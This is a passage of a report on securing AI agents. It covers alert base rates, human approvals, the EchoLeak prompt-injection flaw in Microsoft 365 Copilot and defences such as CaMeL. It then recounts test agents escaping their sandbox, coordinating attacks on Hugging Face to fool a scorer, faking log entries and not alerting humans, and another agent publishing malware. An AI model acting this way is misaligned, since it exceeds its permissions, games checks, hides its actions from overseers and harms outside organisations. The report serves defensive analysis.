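An agent's normal behaviour can also change with its next prompt. Suppose the retailer's agent usually reads 300 customer records a day, until a manager asks it to find everyone who bought a faulty kettle. It then reads 40,000 records, which looks like theft of the database. If the security team loosens the baseline to allow this, a real theft of 40,000 records will look normal. A separate baseline for each kind of task would help if the monitor can identify the task. But the agencies warn that an agent may act differently even when given the same prompt twice.

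An agent that exceeds its task can also look like an intruder. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, an agent got a login error partway through a job and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A hacker might well do the same. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ suggests looking at what happened before and after such an attempt. Here, the login error and the original request would point to an overeager agent. The company should stop the search either way, then look for other footholds if it was an intruder, or change the instructions and leave fewer credentials within reach if it was an overeager agent.

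### Nine real alerts among a thousand

When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents take one million actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
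- Share of alerts that are true: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9 per cent

Only about one alert in 112 is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and one harmful action still gets through.

The argument is older than AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false.

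The company therefore gains much more from reducing false alarms than from catching the one harmful action in 10 that the monitor misses, which would add one true alert. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in every 111,000 harmless actions.

Real monitors may do worse than the invented one. Anthropic's classifier, as first described, wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. At those rates, a million actions would produce about 8 true alerts and 4,000 false ones. Because the test included only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

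The classifier's fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4 per cent, but the share of overreaching actions that went undetected rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

False alarms are less of a problem when nobody has to read them. If Anthropic's classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way to do the job. Thousands of these blocks might be a nuisance, but they wouldn't overwhelm a security team the way thousands of alerts would.

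A company can also check only the actions that change something. If there are 50,000 of these among the million, and they include all 10 harmful ones, the original monitor gives 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so roughly one in seven alerts is real. This assumes that reading is safe, which isn't always true of web pages. Grouping alerts by task also helps, because a single theft may involve dozens of actions that an analyst can review together.

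### Asking a person first

The agencies recommend human approval for actions that could do serious damage or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. Approval can prevent harm that an alert would only report. They want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need it. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents, though copies of one model could all make the same mistake.

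Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security vendor TokenCore, told Global Security Mag that approvals should require a fingerprint on a trusted device. This would stop an agent from approving its own request and prove who approved it, but it wouldn't prove that the person had read the request.

People often don't read permission requests closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

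Anthropic was defending its decision to make the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone responsible for a live customer database might read more carefully. In the study, refusals also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, although people who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with.

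Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. The difference suggests that people pay more attention when the question is worth their time, although a plan may also contain more to disagree with. The retailer would do better to ask a manager about one unusual refund a day than about every refund. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally.

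### Checking the change or checking who makes it

Ryan McCurdy, a vice-president at Liquibase, told Global Security Mag that "The source of the change isn't what determines risk. The change itself does." He would therefore put the main control on changes rather than on the agents that make them. A hijacked agent and a well-behaved one would face the same policies before their actions reached a live system. Liquibase sells software for managing database changes, so McCurdy has a commercial interest in this approach.

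The retailer could have its database refuse to delete more than 100 customer records at once without a recent backup and a second approval. That rule would apply equally to Dana, a backup script and an agent. Its advantages are that the retailer would need no baseline of normal behaviour and wouldn't have to work out whether the agent is malicious, confused or under someone else's control.

A rule in the database would also cover agents that the security team doesn't know about, because it doesn't need to tell agents from other programs. Such agents are hard to find by behaviour alone. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compared agents with "behavioural twins", ordinary programs that run the same commands and make the same pattern of connections but contact a service other than an AI model. Two simple detection rules that ignored which service a program contacted flagged every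 twin as an agent.

The same change can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. An administrator may delete old firewall logs as routine maintenance, while someone else may ask an agent to delete them to hide a theft. Anthropic tested a version of its classifier that saw only the agent's tool calls and not the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions of those tested, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

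When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives it as if it came from the user. Claude Code therefore checks the task at the handover, when its classifier can still compare it with the user's original request. A rule that looked only at the final change would miss a mismatch between the two.

McCurdy's claim that the source doesn't determine risk is also too strong, because some sources are riskier than others. Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, 6 of the 10 harmful actions are among 10,000 that agents take just after reading a message from a stranger. If the company applies the same monitor to only those 10,000, it gets about 5 true alerts and 10 false ones, so about one alert in three is real, compared with one in 112 across all the actions.

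McCurdy accepts some of this. He calls identity and permissions "only part of the answer" and does not propose to drop them. Rules about the change suit actions that are dangerous whoever takes them, such as wiping a database without a backup. The retailer's payment system can enforce a refund limit and reject a second refund on the same order. But the retailer needs a record of which message led to which payment to find out whether the customer wanted her money sent to a new account or the instruction was hidden in someone else's email.

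## EchoLeak and the assistant an outsider could direct

In June 2025 the start-up Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. Copilot draws on the emails, chats and files that an employee can open. An outsider could have obtained some of that material by hiding instructions in an email, without stealing a password or persuading anyone to click on a link. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of security flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

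### What Aim Security found

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, described the attack in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). An outsider sends an employee an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot reads the email, follows the instructions and collects sensitive data from internal files. It also conceals where the instructions came from, so the employee can't trace what happened. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in Aim's demonstration, the data left in a request the attacker could observe.

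Copilot's access rules limit employees to data they are allowed to see, but heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out that this data can include sensitive content. The damage would therefore have depended on who received the email. For example, an email to a payroll clerk could have exposed salaries, and one to a director could have exposed merger plans.

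Aim spent about three months studying how Copilot worked and told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May and finished the patch that month, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a repair and attributed the delay partly to the problem's novelty. Customers didn't have to install anything, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers.

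Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft was reporting on its own product, but it was also in the best position to check. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Gruss told Goldman that he would be "terrified" if he ran a company introducing AI agents. Aim sells protection for such agents, so it benefits from the alarm. But he was right to expect similar flaws elsewhere. Researchers have since found comparable leaks in products from Salesforce, Notion, Google and Anthropic, and in June 2026 Microsoft disclosed another flaw of the same general type in Copilot, which it recorded as *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

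### One stream of text

EchoLeak was a case of prompt injection, which works because a language model can't dependably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of its input. The model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts what should come next.

Developers can use Spotlighting, a technique described by Microsoft (2025), to mark outside text and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. This makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the marks and the warning are part of the same text sequence as the outside content, and the model may still follow the wrong instructions. Microsoft therefore calls Spotlighting a probabilistic defence. A deterministic defence, such as a fixed rule that blocks a known route for leaking data, works every time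 against the attack it covers.

Better labels would not solve the problem for the retailer's agent, because customers are supposed to influence what it does. "Please refund my order" is both data about what the customer wants and a request the agent should act on. An agent that ignored every request in an email would be useless. It has to work out which requests the sender is entitled to make, and it may not be able to tell from the words alone.

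Security engineers solved a problem that looks much the same, called SQL injection. A badly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. The standard remedy, a parameterised query, sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

INCIBE, Spain's national cyber security institute, reproduces a record of EchoLeak in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) that classifies it as "command injection", which is in the same family as SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. He explains that a database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, but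 a language model only predicts the next token, so there is no such separation to enforce. He thinks developers who expect an equivalent of the parameterised query will rely on defences that only reduce the risk.

Simon Willison, who named prompt injection after SQL injection, agrees about the cause. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he writes that both stem from mixing trusted and untrusted content. David C's objection is about the remedy. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins had pushed developers towards safer defaults, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches now that companies are adding language models to most of their applications.

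### The compiler that overwrote the bills

David C suggests an older comparison, from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. They could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information.

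The compiler also kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing information. One day a user gave the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

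The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources. It should have used the customer's authority for the debugging file and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy called it a confused deputy, and security engineers now use the term for any program tricked in this way.

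The parts of the story match EchoLeak closely:

| | Tymshare's compiler | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who lacked authority | A user with no right to change the billing file | An outsider with no right to read the company's data |
| What that person supplied | A file name | Text in an email |
| Authority the program misused | Its permission to write in its home directory | Its access to whatever the employee could read |
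| Check that the program passed | The operating system confirmed the compiler's permission | The access rules confirmed the employee's permission |
| Harm | Tymshare lost its billing information | Private data could have reached the outsider |

Hardy's colleagues first let the compiler choose explicitly between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, each of which identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer who has no right to change the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't trick the compiler into changing it.

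Capabilities work because the compiler writes the two files in separate steps, so a programmer can attach the right authority to each. A language model processes the employee's question and the stranger's email together, and both influence the same answer. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that organisations can reduce the likelihood and damage of an attack but cannot remove the risk, and that they should not use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

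This is convincing about the model, but the software around it can still apply Hardy's principle. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to search the retailer's customer database, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't have that right either. The software can enforce this even if the stranger's text has completely misled the model.

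### Why every check can pass

Suppose Omar, the buyer with the hotel receipts, asks an assistant to summarise his week. One of the emails it reads, sent by an outsider, leads it to open a supplier contract. The assistant has a valid identity, and the authorization check succeeds because Omar is entitled to read the contract. The log accurately records that the assistant opened the contract while working for Omar.

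All of this can be true while the contract leaves the company. The record of delegation that NIST wants would not reveal the problem either, because Omar did delegate his authority. Nothing links the opened contract to the sentence that caused the assistant to open it. Aim's researchers said that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Ordinary access systems give privileges to users and programs but have no category for a paragraph in an email.

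Least privilege would reduce the loss by limiting what Omar's assistant can reach. To prevent the loss entirely, the company would also have to stop the assistant from reading the documents that make it useful to him.

An investigator with the kind of detailed log that David C and the six agencies recommend could find the outsider's email. David C also suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. But an attacker who can buy the same assistant can practise on their own copy first, and the victim's log would then contain no failures. The log may also miss the leak itself. In a related flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so a customer's own monitoring might not have detected it.

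### The comparison with a deceived employee

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a kind of social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving away information or access. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases will do badly against a message that sounds like a normal business request.

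The comparison holds for how authority gets misused. A fraudster who phones Dana and claims to be a director doesn't need her password, because Dana can make the payment herself. Her login is valid, the payment is within her limit and the log correctly names her. Companies already guard against this by capping what one clerk can pay and confirming changes to bank details through a second channel. Both measures would work equally well for an agent.

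It is less helpful as a guide to prevention. After one fraud, the retailer can teach Dana to ring the director back on a number she already has, and she will probably do so from then on. Developers also train models to resist hidden instructions, with some success, but the models do not resist them reliably. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to misdirect 13 models. About 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent for the least, and training methods affected resistance more than general ability did.

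These rates come from a test that favored attackers by letting them see the whole conversation. They also don't show that models are worse than people, who are unreliable too. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. But Dana, unlike a model, doesn't have to work out from the text of each message who employs her. Gruss describes the model's position better when he asks Goldman's readers to imagine "a person that does everything he reads". This exaggerates how often current models obey, but it correctly identifies their weakness, which is that text they read can act as an instruction.

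Another difference is scale. A fraudster usually has to deceive employees one at a time, but a message that works on one copy of an assistant may work on many because the copies share the same weaknesses. In the competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant models also succeeded against other models in 44 to 81 per cent of cases, so buying from several vendors gives only partial protection. Uniformity also helps with repairs, and Microsoft was able to fix EchoLeak for all its customers at once.

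OpenAI wants users to be able to trust its agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", according to The Decoder, which calls the company's comparison of prompt injection with scams misleading. This is a reasonable goal for training, but using it as a security design makes the agent's judgement the main protection, even though OpenAI expects that judgement to fail sometimes. The company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", Fortune (2025) reports.

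### Keeping three things apart

The alternative is to design the system so that an agent can't do much harm even if it follows an attacker's instructions. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise against giving one agent sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outside the company. Willison made the same argument in June 2025, a few days after Aim published EchoLeak, and called the combination the "lethal trifecta". If any one of the three is missing, an outsider can't use the agent to steal data, because the agent has no private data to reveal, receives no instructions from outsiders, or can't send the data out.

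Willison distrusts products that instead try to detect malicious text. Vendors may claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If each of 50 different messages had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one got through (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). An attacker who learned from each failure would probably need fewer messages.

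Removing any part of the combination makes the assistant less useful. An assistant without private data can't answer Omar's questions about his own work. One that never reads untrusted text can't help with email from suppliers, which may be most of his inbox. Willison thinks outward communication is usually the easiest to restrict, but an assistant without it can't check a train time or reply to a hotel.

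In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which restricts the network requests ChatGPT could use to send data out. Willison praised it because the restrictions follow fixed rules and don't depend on another AI model. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" but that people at higher risk would find it worthwhile despite some loss of function.

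It can also be hard to tell what counts as outward communication. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. In May 2026 researchers showed that opening such a message could trigger a request to an outside server and reveal links to private files, even though the message itself went only to the user. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses Claude could visit, but a researcher found an exception in the rule and used it to extract a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

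Blocking every leak would still leave other harm possible. OpenAI acknowledges that hidden text can still make answers wrong in Lockdown Mode. If a supplier's email leads the assistant to report a false bank account number, Omar may send money to that account himself.

### What a stricter design costs

CaMeL, a design proposed in 2025, tries to let an agent use all three ingredients without letting untrusted text control it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program that fixes which tools to use and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't change that program.

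Suppose Omar asks the assistant to send his manager the total from a supplier's invoice. The planning model writes a program with three steps: find the invoice, extract the total, and send it to the manager. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns a figure. If the invoice contains an instruction to send Omar's contracts to someone else, the program has no step that would send them. The figure could still be false, because the supplier wrote the invoice.

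This works only if the planning model can write the program before anyone reads the material. If Omar says "read this file and do what it asks", the steps depend on the file's contents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two attacks on CaMeL succeeded in a task of this kind when CaMeL's policy checks were switched off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful. The paper also reports that its own design, Randori, achieves near-perfect security without that loss, though other groups would need to confirm this.

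Estimates of how much usefulness CaMeL sacrifices vary widely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss comparatively modest on a widely used set of tests and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a much worse trade-off between security and usefulness with newly written attacks. Without a defence, 17.5 per cent of those attacks succeeded. CaMeL cut this to 2.5 per cent but scored only 27.5 per cent for usefulness, whereas another defence, PromptArmor, let through 7.5 per cent of attacks and scored 90 per cent. All these figures are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test cases, so CaMeL may have let through one attack and PromptArmor three.

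A company might prefer PromptArmor for an agent that sorts newsletters. If the agent can read payroll records, the attacks that still succeed could matter more than the lost convenience, especially since an attacker can choose a kind of attack that works.

How a company installs a strict design also matters. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a control modelled on CaMeL and another called Progent, and neither measurably improved security. Progent also reduced usefulness by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models where this was measured. The researchers had adapted both controls to command-line agents, and they caution that the results may not apply to other versions. In the same tests, a defence built into the model did improve security, so a company has reason to use better-trained models as well as outside limits.

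### Defences in 2026

Large companies now combine several partial defences. In July 2026 Microsoft began quarantining emails that its software identifies with high confidence as carrying prompt injections, according to a company notice (Microsoft, 2026). The protection is on by default, but only for customers on certain plans. Microsoft still advises developers to assume that such attacks are inevitable and to design systems that limit the damage.

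The most encouraging published result comes from Anthropic, which commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent in auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4 per cent. The uncertainty is larger than that because the attempts covered only 72 scenarios.

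Willison would like to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such check could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine part of the job. *The Devil is in the Context* reports that a selection of existing attacks all failed against a recent model, even without a defence, but more than one in six of its new attacks succeeded. A perfect score may therefore mean that the test's attacks are too weak for the model.

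Some effective limits would cause the retailer little trouble. While its agent handles a customer's message, the database could show it only that customer's orders, and the payment system could send refunds only to the card that paid. An outsider who took control of the agent would then find it hard to reach other customers' records or redirect the money. A customer who had closed her card account would have to speak to staff for a refund.

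## The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed them to do this, whereas EchoLeak depended on an outsider who wrote a misleading email. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a target program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

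The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. The METR report is by two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who had spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

### From a message board to an attack

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. But the agents shared an internal store of software packages, and they could read what others wrote there. In May, an agent in training needed a file it didn't have, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own.

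OpenAI gives these dates for what followed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds the intrusion and replaces the store |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
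| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking them to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the link public |

The agents ran their own code in 41 places in the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company also reported the intrusion to the police. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind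 breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Another founder, Thomas Wolf, said in November that the agents had stolen no critical data. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* also reports his complaint that safety restrictions stopped commercial AI models from helping to analyse the attack, so his staff had to use an open model. The attackers had been running without such restrictions.

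### How the agents worked together

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR traces the board to one agent that had concluded its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget took over its notes and began to assign work to others. While it was active, this second agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of them on to others.

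The agents developed rules for shared work. They named an owner for each task, and any agent could post "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop a step. The rules worked unevenly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead when none did.

After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whichever agent had first claimed the name, but nothing confirmed that the first claim was legitimate. A company's directory is supposed to provide that confirmation when somebody registers an agent.

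Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Agents with little budget left ran experiments that could crash their own runs, occasionally under heavy pressure from other agents acting as recruiters.

The 700 agents in the attack were less independent than 700 employees would have been, because nearly all of them ran on the same model. Whatever led one to join was likely to lead others to join, as with two approvers that are copies of each other. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. Agents also seemed to understand very terse messages at once, which METR suggests may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

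Their restraint was just as uneven. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. METR thinks the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the hacking.

### What drove the agents

According to METR, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

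METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags and passed. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* describes the agents as "defeating a control that did not exist".

OpenAI gives a simpler motive, saying the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* likewise calls Hugging Face a shortcut to the solutions. The agents' behavior fits METR's reading better. An agent seeking only the answer had little reason to continue once it could generate the flag, but many spent days on ways to disguise how they had got it.

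But the two motives overlapped. METR had software examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The software found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30, but METR concedes that the two were often hard to tell apart.

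The evidence is unusually rich, with about 1,300 records that include the agents' full written reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigators also could not question the research model. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, although they say it removed nothing important beyond what they note. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

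The agents' written reasoning is more credible because they seemed uninterested in altering it, apparently thinking the scorer would not read it. By contrast, at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained faked entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could see. Notes that a writer expects to stay private are better evidence than an explanation prepared for an inspector, but a model's written reasoning may still not show what produced its behaviour.

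METR found in the records that agents had often written that Hugging Face was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. These findings contradict Fortune's (2026) early report, in July, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

None of the agents told a person. A search of all the records found that between three and six considered it and none tried. This is discouraging for Martin and Mercer's idea that models could report on one another like colleagues. However, some agents wrote that they had no user to tell, and they did not look for another way to report. A company could at least give its agents a clear way to report problems and test whether they use it.

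### What the two views explain

The actor view explains well what the defenders had to do. The agents were intruders at Hugging Face but insiders at OpenAI, where they were allowed to install software from the package store. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. A week later OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages and began to rebuild the affected systems. Engineers repairing a faulty program might not think to look for accounts it had created.

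The agents' aims also went beyond their assignment. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and nobody had asked them to help one another or investigate the scorer. ITWeb nevertheless objects to the word "rogue" if it implies independence. The agents earned and bought nothing, they ran entirely on machines that other people paid for, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

To explain why the attack happened at all, the tool view is more useful. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. From those figures, an unsolved task was far more likely to come up there than a solved one:

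(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

Part of this gap may be due to running time, because agents work longer on hard tasks and OpenAI found that longer runs were more likely to end up on the board. But people had also set the time limits.

OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the training sometimes rewarded cheating by mistake. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, though the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and received a reward.

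OpenAI staff had chances to intervene. On 27 June they traced the alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board, but they let the test continue. In early July they found that agents had taken over the store, yet the tests resumed within two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response did not realize at the time how significant the messages were.

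After the attack, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use. The agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is a company's preliminary result about its own product, but it suggests that the set-up made a large difference. The customer set-up would not necessarily have prevented the attack, though. Even if it had reduced the 700 attackers to seven, those might have been enough, since individual agents made the main discoveries.

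OpenAI's choices therefore explain most of how the attack happened and who could have prevented it. That explanation was of little use to Hugging Face's security staff on 11 July, who had no control over OpenAI's tests and faced something that searched, adapted and shared what it learned.

### A "misconfigured" test at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at the end of July. In one, the setup instructions for a test named a software package that did not exist. The agent, which ran on Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. One of those systems was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials from it to get into a security company's infrastructure.

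Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the incidents to misconfigured evaluations. This explanation is useful because it identifies a human error that somebody can correct. It accounts for the agent's ability to reach outside systems, but not for its decision to publish malware once it could. A misconfigured backup script might copy files to the wrong place, but it would not write an attack.

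OpenAI's wording attributes more of the problem to the agents. In its summary, OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", though in its full report it also describes the attack as an outlier produced by a rare combination of events. An investigator needs both kinds of description because the agent's tendencies and the settings that left the network open have to be corrected separately.

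The attack is easier to call an outlier for its scale than for the agents' behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log them and let independent researchers examine the worst. Agents from other companies have improvised message boards too.

### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. In August it paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes this pause to an agent that got past a network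 filter during training. OpenAI also postponed the release of a new model.

OpenAI had focused its monitoring on agents that write code for its own staff. It has since extended this to the training and testing of its most advanced models, where software now checks the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get round security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

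This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI will lose some harmless experiments, since most alerts about rare events are false. The company says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement knowing what the agents had done. The system will also be less useful if future agents write down their plans less openly.

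OpenAI has added more training examples about unauthorised access and harm to outsiders, and more training signals that discourage cheating. It is setting thresholds at which misconduct should halt a training run, and is training agents to be more wary of messages from unverified sources. It has also put two separate layers of network controls around risky tests, which would help whatever the agents intended, because a single flaw is no longer enough for them to escape.

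### The Medicare portal

In August, during a review of misaligned model activity, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (19 June in Australia). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. According to OpenAI, the agent read internal program files and settings and created a small test file, but the company found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

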